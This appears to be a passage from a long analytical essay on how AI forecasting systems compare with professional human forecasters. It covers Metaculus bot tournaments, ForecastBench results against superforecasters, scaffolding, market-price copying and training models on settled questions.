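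This success will be hard to copy in other fields because the weather archive depends heavily on physics. Instrument measurements have large gaps, especially over the oceans and in earlier decades, and meteorologists fill them by combining the measurements with a physics-based model. GenCast learned from the resulting maps and starts each new forecast from one. Records of elections and companies also have gaps, but historians have no equations that could fill them.

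## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Public events have no archive as good as the weather's, but they test AI fairly because no forecaster can see the outcomes in advance. Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments for bots and puts some of the same questions to a team of its professional forecasters, or Pros.

### How the comparison works

In Metaculus's spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, 173 bots competed on 297 questions that settled between January and May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Just over half the questions were yes-or-no, and the rest required a number or a choice from a list.

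A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed an hour and a half later. Developers could improve their bots during the season, but the Metaculus rules forbade a "human in the loop", so nobody could adjust a bot's forecast before submission.

The ten Pros answered a random third of the questions, of which 99 counted. They had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, and hid the bots' forecasts too. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so both sides had access to almost the same news.

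Metaculus then turned each side into a team. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, because choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. The Pros also qualified through their performance on earlier questions.

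### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

A forecaster's peer score is the average of her head-to-head scores, which are based on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, against each of her rivals. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to an event, and the event happens:

- 80% forecaster: (28.8 + 69.3) / 2 = +49.0
- 60% forecaster: (−28.8 + 40.5) / 2 = +5.9
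- 40% forecaster: (−69.3 − 40.5) / 2 = −54.9

Peer scores add up to zero. If a question is so surprising that every forecaster gives the actual outcome half the probability they otherwise would, the peer scores don't change. The tournament uses "spot" peer scores, which count only the forecast that stands when the question closes.

A negative head-to-head score means that the bot team did worse than the Pro team. An average score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave about 41% to an outcome that the Pros gave 50%, while an average of −1.25 means that it gave 49.4%.

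### From a clear loss to a near tie

The table shows every season for which Metaculus has published a comparison with the Pros. The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its interval is an estimate based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Kinds of question | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Yes-or-no | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
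| Q4 2024 | Yes-or-no | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | Mixed | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | Mixed | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | Mixed | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | Mixed | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

During the first four seasons the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, partly because the contest changed. As Wilson and Bash explain, the tournament added numeric and multiple-choice questions only in the first quarter of 2025, and the bots did badly on them. The Pros were changing too, and told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

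Some evidence suggests the bots were improving all along. Metaculus kept one bot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and it fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. If that bot stayed roughly the same, the field must have improved. Ranks are a crude measure, though, and OpenAI made small changes to the model during that time.

The bots' score improved by nineteen points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors and too large to put down to chance. A change in the mix of questions accounts for only about one of those points. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. Applying those scores to the spring 2026 mix, which had fewer multiple-choice questions, gives an overall score of −18.7 instead of −20.0.

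The two teams' forecasts also came closer together on individual questions. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. Some of that drop could have come from easier questions, on which every sensible forecaster gives nearly the same answer, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule this out.

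The interval around the score of −1.25 includes both a small bot lead and a Pro lead of nearly five points, so the score doesn't show that the two sides are equal. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, their margins were often larger.

Counting wins can mislead when two forecasters differ in confidence. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% and another 10% to each of a hundred events, and seven happen. The first forecaster wins 93 questions by 5.4 points each and loses seven by 69.3 points each, so she finishes only about 18 points ahead, or 0.18 per question. The Pros' 64% win rate may reflect a difference in confidence more than a difference in knowledge.

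Individual scores favour the Pros more strongly. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. Metaculus cautions that ranking so many individuals leaves more room for luck than comparing two teams. The ranking also uses total points, so it penalises a bot that misses questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the Pros had. But it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, and the interval around its average runs from 11 to 35.

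Individual Pros beat the bots even though the teams were almost level, probably in part because the Pros could read each other's forecasts. Each Pro's forecast already included some of what the others knew, so combining the ten added less than combining bots that had worked separately. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 or slightly better.

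By summer 2026 only four Pros finished above every bot, although Pros still held six of the top ten places. Wilson finds no significant change in the team scores since spring (p = 0.784). The summer season was therefore a second near tie, which makes it less likely that the spring result was a fluke. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a different benchmark.

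### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, while humans came third and fourth. According to the Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants had forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

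This result is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards being closer than others for longer, which suits a program that can answer every question at once and check the news every day. Finally, Liang's bot came to attention because it won, and the winner among hundreds of contestants has probably had some luck. Metaculus uses separate questions to choose the bot team it compares with the Pros.

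In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot's standing depended on whether it was compared with everyone who signed up or only with those who kept forecasting. Metaculus reports that one of its own bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, slightly below the middle.

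Copying is another possible problem. Metaculus's main site shows participants the crowd's combined forecast at some point, so they can move their own forecasts towards it. In the Pro comparison, the human forecasts stay hidden throughout.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition games, though it was written by a forecaster with a reason to play them up. The forecaster works with the AI start-up Preseen, which came third in the spring Cup. The autumn 2026 Cup runs until 1 January 2027 and has no final result yet.

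### Better models and better scaffolds

A bot can improve because its language model or its scaffold gets better. The scaffold is the surrounding program, which searches for information, runs several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the programme that includes the bot tournaments, measures the models separately by giving each new model the same task with a fixed prompt.

The prompt is about thirty lines long and has changed little since 2024. It supplies the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The model makes five forecasts this way, and the program combines them.

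On this test, the best general models have gained about 0.9 peer points a month. In the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points. At that rate, their lead equals six to twelve months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of progress, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates the gap between general models and specialised forecasters at about six months.

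These figures roughly explain the bots' improvement against the Pros. About nine months separate the second quarter of 2025 from the spring 2026 season, enough for models to gain some 8 points. Better scaffolds could add another 5 to 11, for a total of 13 to 19. The observed improvement was 18.8. The sum is rough because it combines scores from different sets of questions and because bot makers already had some scaffolds in 2025. But those early scaffolds seem to have added little, since Metaculus's best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. It fell to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus found in a survey of bot makers that scaffold choices mattered much more once everyone was using a leading model.

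It's less clear which parts of a scaffold improve the forecasts. According to its developer, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of search at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines several forecasts. Metaculus repeats this description but declines to credit any part of it for the bot's success. In the autumn 2025 survey, bots that used more sources of research tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), but this may be because better developers did more of everything.

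There is firmer support for correcting the bots' probabilities with a simple formula fitted to their past errors. In Metaculus's analysis of two seasons, this addition improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It uses answers that arrive late directly, and needs only a modest archive of settled questions.

In May 2026, before the spring comparison was out, Metaculus extended the trend in a straight line and projected that plain bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. If a scaffold puts a bot nine months ahead, bots with scaffolds should overtake the Pros around September 2026. The spring and summer results are consistent with that estimate, though they show bots drawing level with the Pros and not yet overtaking them.

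### Did skill carry over from mathematics and code?

In mid-2025 AI trailed the Pros at forecasting, as the strict feedback-loop account predicts. The bot team had just lost to them by 20 points a question when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. A year later the bots were nearly level with the Pros.

Questions didn't settle any sooner over this period. If anything, the wait grew longer, since seasons lasted three months in 2025 and about four in 2026. A constant delay can't explain a gap that almost disappears. One could still argue that progress only starts later where answers are slow, but then the handicap in this kind of forecasting lasted about a year.

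The obvious explanation is transfer, meaning that a model that learns to work carefully through problems in mathematics and code may use the same habits on a question about an election. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that its author doubted language models were the right tool for forecasting until their success on open mathematical problems changed his mind. That is one forecaster's impression, but Metaculus also has some experimental evidence.

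In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models twice each, once at a standard setting and once with longer reasoning. The version with longer reasoning won all eight comparisons. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 peer points with longer reasoning and 4.6 at the standard setting. If the two settings were equally good, this result would happen by chance only one time in 256, although the comparisons used the same questions and so are not fully independent. The result fits the transfer explanation well, because long reasoning is the skill that training on problems that can be marked quickly has developed most. The same comparison gave mixed results in the second quarter of 2025, when the version of OpenAI's o3 with more reasoning did worse than the ordinary one.

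These results do not prove transfer. Some of the monthly gain on the fixed prompt may come from fresher data, because newer models know more recent history and a model's forecasts get worse as its knowledge ages. Metaculus cites a test called Daily Oracle, in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years for this reason, and supplying news articles recovered only part of the loss. AI companies could also have trained their models on settled forecasting questions, as some start-ups do. And with an improved prompt, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not build as a reasoning model, came seventh among Metaculus's own bots in spring, just ahead of a version of o4-mini that reasons at length.

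Bot makers get feedback on forecasting itself, some of it quickly. Metaculus runs a two-week tournament called MiniBench, which 54% of the bot makers surveyed in autumn 2025 had found useful. Start-ups can also rerun their bots on old questions as often as they like. On the loose reading of the feedback-loop account, where old answers are as useful as new ones, we should expect AI to catch up this way.

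But this kind of practice doesn't seem to have been essential. Bots with no systematic testing on old questions have regularly placed well, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten in spring 2026. In the autumn 2025 survey, the development time people reported was almost unrelated to their score, with a correlation of 0.08. The fixed-prompt bots are stronger evidence. Nobody retuned them between seasons, yet they improved whenever a better general model became available.

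If transfer is the main cause, fast checking still explains why AI got good at mathematics first, but it no longer implies that AI will stay behind on tasks whose answers arrive late. It is unclear how far the skill transfers. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Experts there still thought AI was worse than the best superforecasters at these questions.

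The comparison with the Pros can't show whether AI falls further behind when answers take longer to arrive, because every question resolves within a few months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point about Metaculus. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in AI's limits, but the point is correct.

The timing also counts against the data-abundance account. News, statistics and past questions were almost as plentiful in mid-2025 as in early 2026, so the supply of data can't explain most of the change. Fresher training data and better searching probably explain some of it. The data were already there, but bots had become better at finding and using them. Preseen's bot, for example, read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board, which few human forecasters would have done.

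The uncertainty-ceiling account has done better so far. The difference between bots and Pros has been close to zero for two seasons, which could mean that both are near the limit Narayanan and Kapoor described, or that the bots are still improving and happened to be passing the Pros. A third or fourth season near zero would favour the ceiling account.

Bots may be slow to take a clear lead, even without a ceiling, because the Pros use AI too. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If Pros keep adopting the best tools, a bot has to beat people who already have much of the same information.

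### How long a forecast takes

Testing the task-horizon account requires knowing how long a skilled person takes to research a forecast, and estimates vary widely. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says a model can do in half an hour what would take its author a week. The Pros had three days for each question, but that deadline doesn't show how many hours they worked.

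Under METR's formula, the predicted success rate depends heavily on which task length is chosen. OpenAI's o3, which powered Metaculus's best plain bot in mid-2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. With METR's typical slope, it should succeed about 40% of the time at a three-hour task and 6% of the time at a forty-hour one. With a horizon of sixteen hours, METR's minimum figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the rates rise to 81% and 31%. For either task length, AI should have become much better at forecasting within a year, and it did.

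The account fits the year before less well. If horizons double every 89 days, they should have grown about eightfold between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, yet the bots' deficit on yes-or-no questions rose from 11.3 to 14.8 points. With a similar increase over the next nine months or so, the bots nearly tied the Pros. The Pros' own improvement may have hidden some of the bots' progress in the first period, but the formula doesn't explain such a sudden change.

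The plain bots' results also fit the account poorly. These bots read one news summary and produce five short forecasts, skipping most of the work that would take a person a week, yet one of them came second in mid-2025. If the length of the research were the main obstacle, it should have done far worse than a scaffolded bot.

By the autumn, making more calls to a language model seemed to help. Prize-winning bots made about 28 calls for each question, against 7 for the others, and usually divided them between research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. The winners differed in other ways too, so the number of calls may not be the reason they won. A better test would record how many hours a Pro spends on each question and check whether the bots fall further behind on questions that take a Pro longer.

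## ForecastBench: questions with and without a long data record

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters separately on questions about subjects with long statistical records and questions about subjects with hardly any. Metaculus mixes the two kinds of question, so its season scores can't show how much the records matter.

### Dataset questions and market questions

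A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from public time series, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of protests. One example in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is whether the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a later date than on 21 July 2024, the day the forecast is due. The forecaster sees a recent reading of 17.95°C, can look up the station's history, and gives a separate probability for each of eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Past winters suggest that the answer for one of those dates, 17 January 2025, is almost certainly no.

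Market questions come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. One asked whether the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana, would make up less than half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. A fungus is attacking it, and the only close precedent is the previous leading variety, the Gros Michel, whose export trade was ended by a related fungus. The forecaster sees the platform's current price or crowd forecast, which was 48% for this question, and gives a single probability.

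There is plenty of news and background information on both questions, but only the temperature question has thousands of past cases. Comparing dataset questions with market questions therefore tests the version of the data-abundance account in which the data that matter are past cases. If that version is right, AI should catch up with superforecasters on dataset questions well before it does on market questions.

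The sorting is imperfect. Good Judgment points out that the market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both questions have long data records, and grouping them with the market questions makes the effect of a long record look smaller than it is.

### The first round, in July 2024

For its first comparison, the institute gave 39 superforecasters and the AI models the same 200 questions. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The dataset scores cover forecasts up to 180 days ahead. When a market question had not yet settled, the institute scored it against the platform's latest crowd forecast.

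| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| General public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, shown market prices | 0.162 | 0.095 |

Without market prices, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 on dataset questions and 0.059 on market questions. The data account predicts this larger gap on market questions, but the superforecasters could see the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's public files, found that all 90 market questions in the human set included a price. When Claude was also given the prices, the gap on market questions fell to 0.033. GPT-4 Turbo with the prices trailed by 0.021 on market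 questions and 0.044 on dataset questions, the opposite of what the data account predicts.

A market price can substitute for missing data because it combines what many people know about an event. This makes comparing questions with and without a long data record a less clean test than it first appears.

### How AI caught up on both

The Forecasting Research Institute now reports results on the Brier Index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Good Judgment reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, and Dominus confirms these figures. According to the institute, AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July it announced that a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

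The order fits the data account, but the gap between the two dates is small and partly due to the leaderboard's rules. The institute waits 50 days after a system's first forecasts before adding it to the main leaderboard. Dominus dates the crossing on market questions to 29 June, exactly 50 days after 10 May, the date in the name of Cassi's entry, so the system was probably already making forecasts this good in May. A long data record seems to have given AI a head start of months at most.

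Models also improved quickly on questions with few past cases. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models were improving by 0.020 Brier points a year on dataset questions. On market questions, models without tools or access to the prices were improving by 0.036 a year, though they had started further behind and so had more room to improve.

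The methods don't suggest that past cases were essential either. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, asked the two best outside teams in January 2026 how their systems worked. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi used two OpenAI models with a more elaborate scaffold that broke each question into smaller ones and searched for news on each. The two systems tied for second place, behind the superforecasters. xAI's system was mostly a good general model with a search engine, which fits the Metaculus evidence that general ability carries over to forecasting.

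### Unequal waits

The two kinds of question take different lengths of time to settle, which weakens the comparison. Dataset questions settle after waits fixed in advance at 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, then three, five and ten years. A market question settles when events decide it. One question in the September 2025 round, about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan, had a deadline two days after the forecasts were due, while the banana question could stay open until 2035.

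The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and Dominus counts 57 that had settled by August 2026. They also had 521 scored forecasts on the other 110 questions, which were dataset questions. That is nearly five per question, about as many as we would expect if the five resolution dates up to a year out had passed. Their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027.

A new AI system has a much shorter record. If Cassi's system first forecast on 10 May, by mid-July it could have outcomes only for the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts and for market questions that settled within about two months. Its results therefore compare questions with and without a long data record at roughly the same delay. The superforecasters' scores include much longer waits. The institute adjusts for each question's difficulty, which should remove some of this mismatch, but comparing only questions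 that settled after the same number of days would be safer.

The parity finding therefore applies to questions that resolve within weeks or perhaps a few months. It can't show whether AI falls behind on those that take years.

Dataset questions could eventually provide a good test of whether the gap between AI and superforecasters widens as the wait for an answer grows. Each question is asked over waits ranging from a week to ten years, with the same data series and archive. The headline scores pool the different dates, which hides any such pattern.

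### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

Superforecasters and the latest AI systems have no questions in common, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. For each market question, the institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's Brier score. On their 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score in August was slightly better, at −0.0220. For dataset questions, the institute estimates each question's difficulty from how well forecasters did on it. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

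In July the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the best systems differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute could not reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy.

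As with the Metaculus scores, that doesn't show equal accuracy. Dominus gives 95% intervals for the two adjusted scores on market questions, from which one can estimate the uncertainty in the difference:

- Difference: −0.0220 − (−0.0173) = −0.0047
- Standard error: √(0.0089² + 0.0086²) ≈ 0.0124
- 95% interval: about −0.029 to +0.020

On the market questions, Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. In October 2025, the superforecasters were ahead of the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, by 0.020 overall, and the institute called that a superforecaster lead. So the market results alone can't rule out an AI deficit that large. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

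Even so, the finding is stronger than most earlier claims of parity. Metaculus's review, *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, casts doubt on several papers that tested models on questions that had already settled, where a search can turn up the answer. ForecastBench avoids this problem because all its forecasts are about events that have not happened yet.

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The January update kept the same month. A system became statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July, four months before the projected date and well inside the interval. But the projection was for when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, and a system becomes statistically indistinguishable from them some time before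 its score matches theirs. The early date is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

The interval was also too narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that the institute's trend lines are based on a few leading models over about two years, and that the intervals don't account for the possibility that progress stops being linear.

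Superforecasters had expected AI to take longer to beat them outright. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Many respondents added that an AI win would mean less than it seemed, because of how the benchmark works.

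### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The difficulty adjustment addresses part of the complaint. In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusual mix of market questions, and found that correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

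The adjustment still assumes that market prices are about as accurate in 2026 as they were in 2024. If they have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, beating them by 0.022 is a greater achievement than it would have been two years ago. If they have become less accurate, Cassi's score overstates its ability. The best reply to the complaint is that Wilson also reports a near tie outside ForecastBench, on Metaculus, which collects new forecasts from its Pros each season.

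The old baseline makes the published index easy to misread. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because the index includes a constant based on the average difficulty of all market questions, and newer questions were harder. Comparing an AI's August score with the superforecasters' April score would underrate the AI by almost five points.

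The institute has announced another superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results have appeared yet. Good Judgment expects the new round to "merely reset the clock" if the design stays the same.

### Did the superforecasters work alone?

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although discussion and updating are central to how they normally forecast. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine-day exercise Karger and colleagues let the participants see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. The human score is also the median of several forecasts, eight per question on average.

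A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post made the opposite objection. The commenter said the institute was comparing one language model with a crowd of superforecasters, and that a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5, but less so for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment is right that ForecastBench doesn't measure how well forecasters update. The superforecasters submitted their final forecasts in July 2024 and could not revise them as news came in, whereas Good Judgment's clients pay for forecasts that change with events. AI systems on ForecastBench can't revise their forecasts either, so this limit doesn't obviously favour one side. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that every question is yes-or-no, while most of the company's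 client work needs probabilities for several outcomes or a range of numbers.

### Copying the market price

The most serious objection is that AI may be copying other people's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues investigated why GPT-4.5 was still first on market questions after newer models had joined, and found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not say whether the newer systems do the same. It also notes that an AI that relied on market trackers only matched the market in a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions.

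Copying the market price works fairly well, but it doesn't match the superforecasters. The price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who always copied it would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August, and one who always copied the latest price would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

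The superforecasters used the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, and if that differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews it. The review improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, according to Bastani and colleagues, more than half of the overall gap between AI and superforecasters at the time.

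Simpler systems gain far more from the market price. The institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, their median score was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, the median rose to 68.1, still worse than copying the price unchanged. A high score on market questions can therefore depend a great deal on the people who set the price. These models have no access to news, so the result doesn't show how a system with a search engine would do without the price.

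It is harder to establish whether any system improves on the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Some correction is necessary because a few entries out of hundreds will beat the market by luck. One superforecaster in the February survey had made the same point about the benchmark, where new systems enter every two weeks.

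But this correction was too strict to detect a lone winner among the 527 entries. That entry would have needed a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Dominus estimated the p-values by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, which can't produce one below 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to pass. The absence of a winner is therefore much weaker evidence than the 442 losers.

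Tested individually, Cassi's system beat the market with a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters with 0.017. Dominus defends testing these two without a correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is a good defense for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its reference in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well on market questions, many of which must also be in Dominus's data. So the superforecasters probably did add information beyond the market price, but Cassi's system needs to be tested on new questions.

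The dataset questions have no crowd forecast to copy, so none of this affects them. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only those questions. A system can appear there after about ten days, so many of the scores come from forecasts made one week ahead.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

Parity on ForecastBench, like the near ties on Metaculus, could mean that AI and human forecasters have both reached the limit of what can be predicted, or that AI is in the process of overtaking humans. The scores would look the same either way. Suppose every event on a list has a true probability of 9%. A forecaster who knows this would average a Brier score of 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082, and nobody could expect to do better without knowing the outcomes in advance. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their settled market questions.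 That could be nearly perfect or leave a lot of room for improvement, depending on how predictable the events were.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents and then disputes the case that forecasting accuracy is close to its limit. The case comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on cinema takings. The argument is that if markets full of motivated people improved so little on simple models, perhaps there was little more to know.

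Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. In the sports data, good forecasters scored about 0.04 Brier points better than they would have by always answering 50%. Metaculus's Pros beat that baseline by about 0.13, so world events are evidently more predictable than matches. This difference is a good reason not to apply the sports result to politics, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

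Alexander also guesses where AI might level off, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfection is 100. If AI gains as much over people as markets gained over simple models, it would level off at 56. If it gains as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, claims to have gained over ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. Both figures assume that a future improvement will be as large as a past one, so they are illustrations more than evidence. He sees about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

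Samotsvety's record is more useful than the extrapolation. If one human team consistently beats ordinary superforecasters, then ordinary superforecasters have not reached the limit of human forecasting. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was particularly about teams of trained people. Such teams would be stronger opponents than the 2024 superforecasters, who had only a few days to work together.

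So far the prediction has held. AI has no clear lead over skilled people on ForecastBench's market questions or in the Metaculus tournaments. Its apparent lead on dataset questions is weak evidence against the prediction, because most of those questions concern subjects such as share prices and temperatures, and the institute thinks AI has a natural advantage in looking up figures. Results for the questions about protests and riots alone would be a closer test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

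The prediction has barely been tested, though, because AI trailed the best people until 2026. ForecastBench would also be slow to detect a lead. AI scores on market questions have been improving by about 0.015 a year, and with the current sample a lead has to reach about 0.024 to be statistically significant. At that rate, a system that started level would need more than a year and a half to build a significant lead. A larger set of new superforecaster forecasts would shorten that time.

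Forecasts about AI itself suggest that forecasting can still improve. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which the essay counts among their failures. Bad luck would produce errors in both directions, so repeated errors in the same direction suggest a mistake that a better forecaster could correct. Some experts reply that progress in different areas of AI is so closely linked that these misses amount to a single surprise.

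## Training models to forecast on questions already settled

The bots that matched Metaculus's professionals ran mostly on general-purpose language models. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, staff at the forecasting start-up Mantic describe the winning approach in tournaments as an off-the-shelf model plus a program that gathers information for it. They knew of no off-the-shelf model that its maker had trained specifically to forecast.

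Several groups have now trained models to forecast using archives of settled questions, so the models don't have to wait for outcomes. If the loose reading of the feedback-loop account is right, these models should improve.

### From an outcome to a reward

Take a question that Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, gave to a model they had trained: would Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026? The model could use only information from before 11 June. It searched the web and answered 20%, and the question settled as no. In their method, the reward for a forecast is one minus its squared error:

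1 − (0.20 − 0)² = 0.96

A high score may be easy to get on this question, so 0.96 alone doesn't show whether 20% was a good answer. During training, the model therefore attempts each question several times (eight in this experiment), and the program compares each attempt's score with the average. The table adds three invented forecasts to the real one.

| Forecast | Reward if no | Compared with average | Reward if yes | Compared with average |
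|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | +0.13 | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| 20% | 0.96 | +0.10 | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 40% | 0.84 | −0.02 | 0.64 | +0.13 |
| 60% | 0.64 | −0.22 | 0.84 | +0.33 |

Since the answer was no, training would make the model more likely to repeat the searches and reasoning behind the two lower forecasts, and less likely to repeat those behind the two higher ones. Some teams use a logarithmic score instead. Under either rule, a model scores best on average by reporting the probability that its evidence supports.

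### Results on past questions

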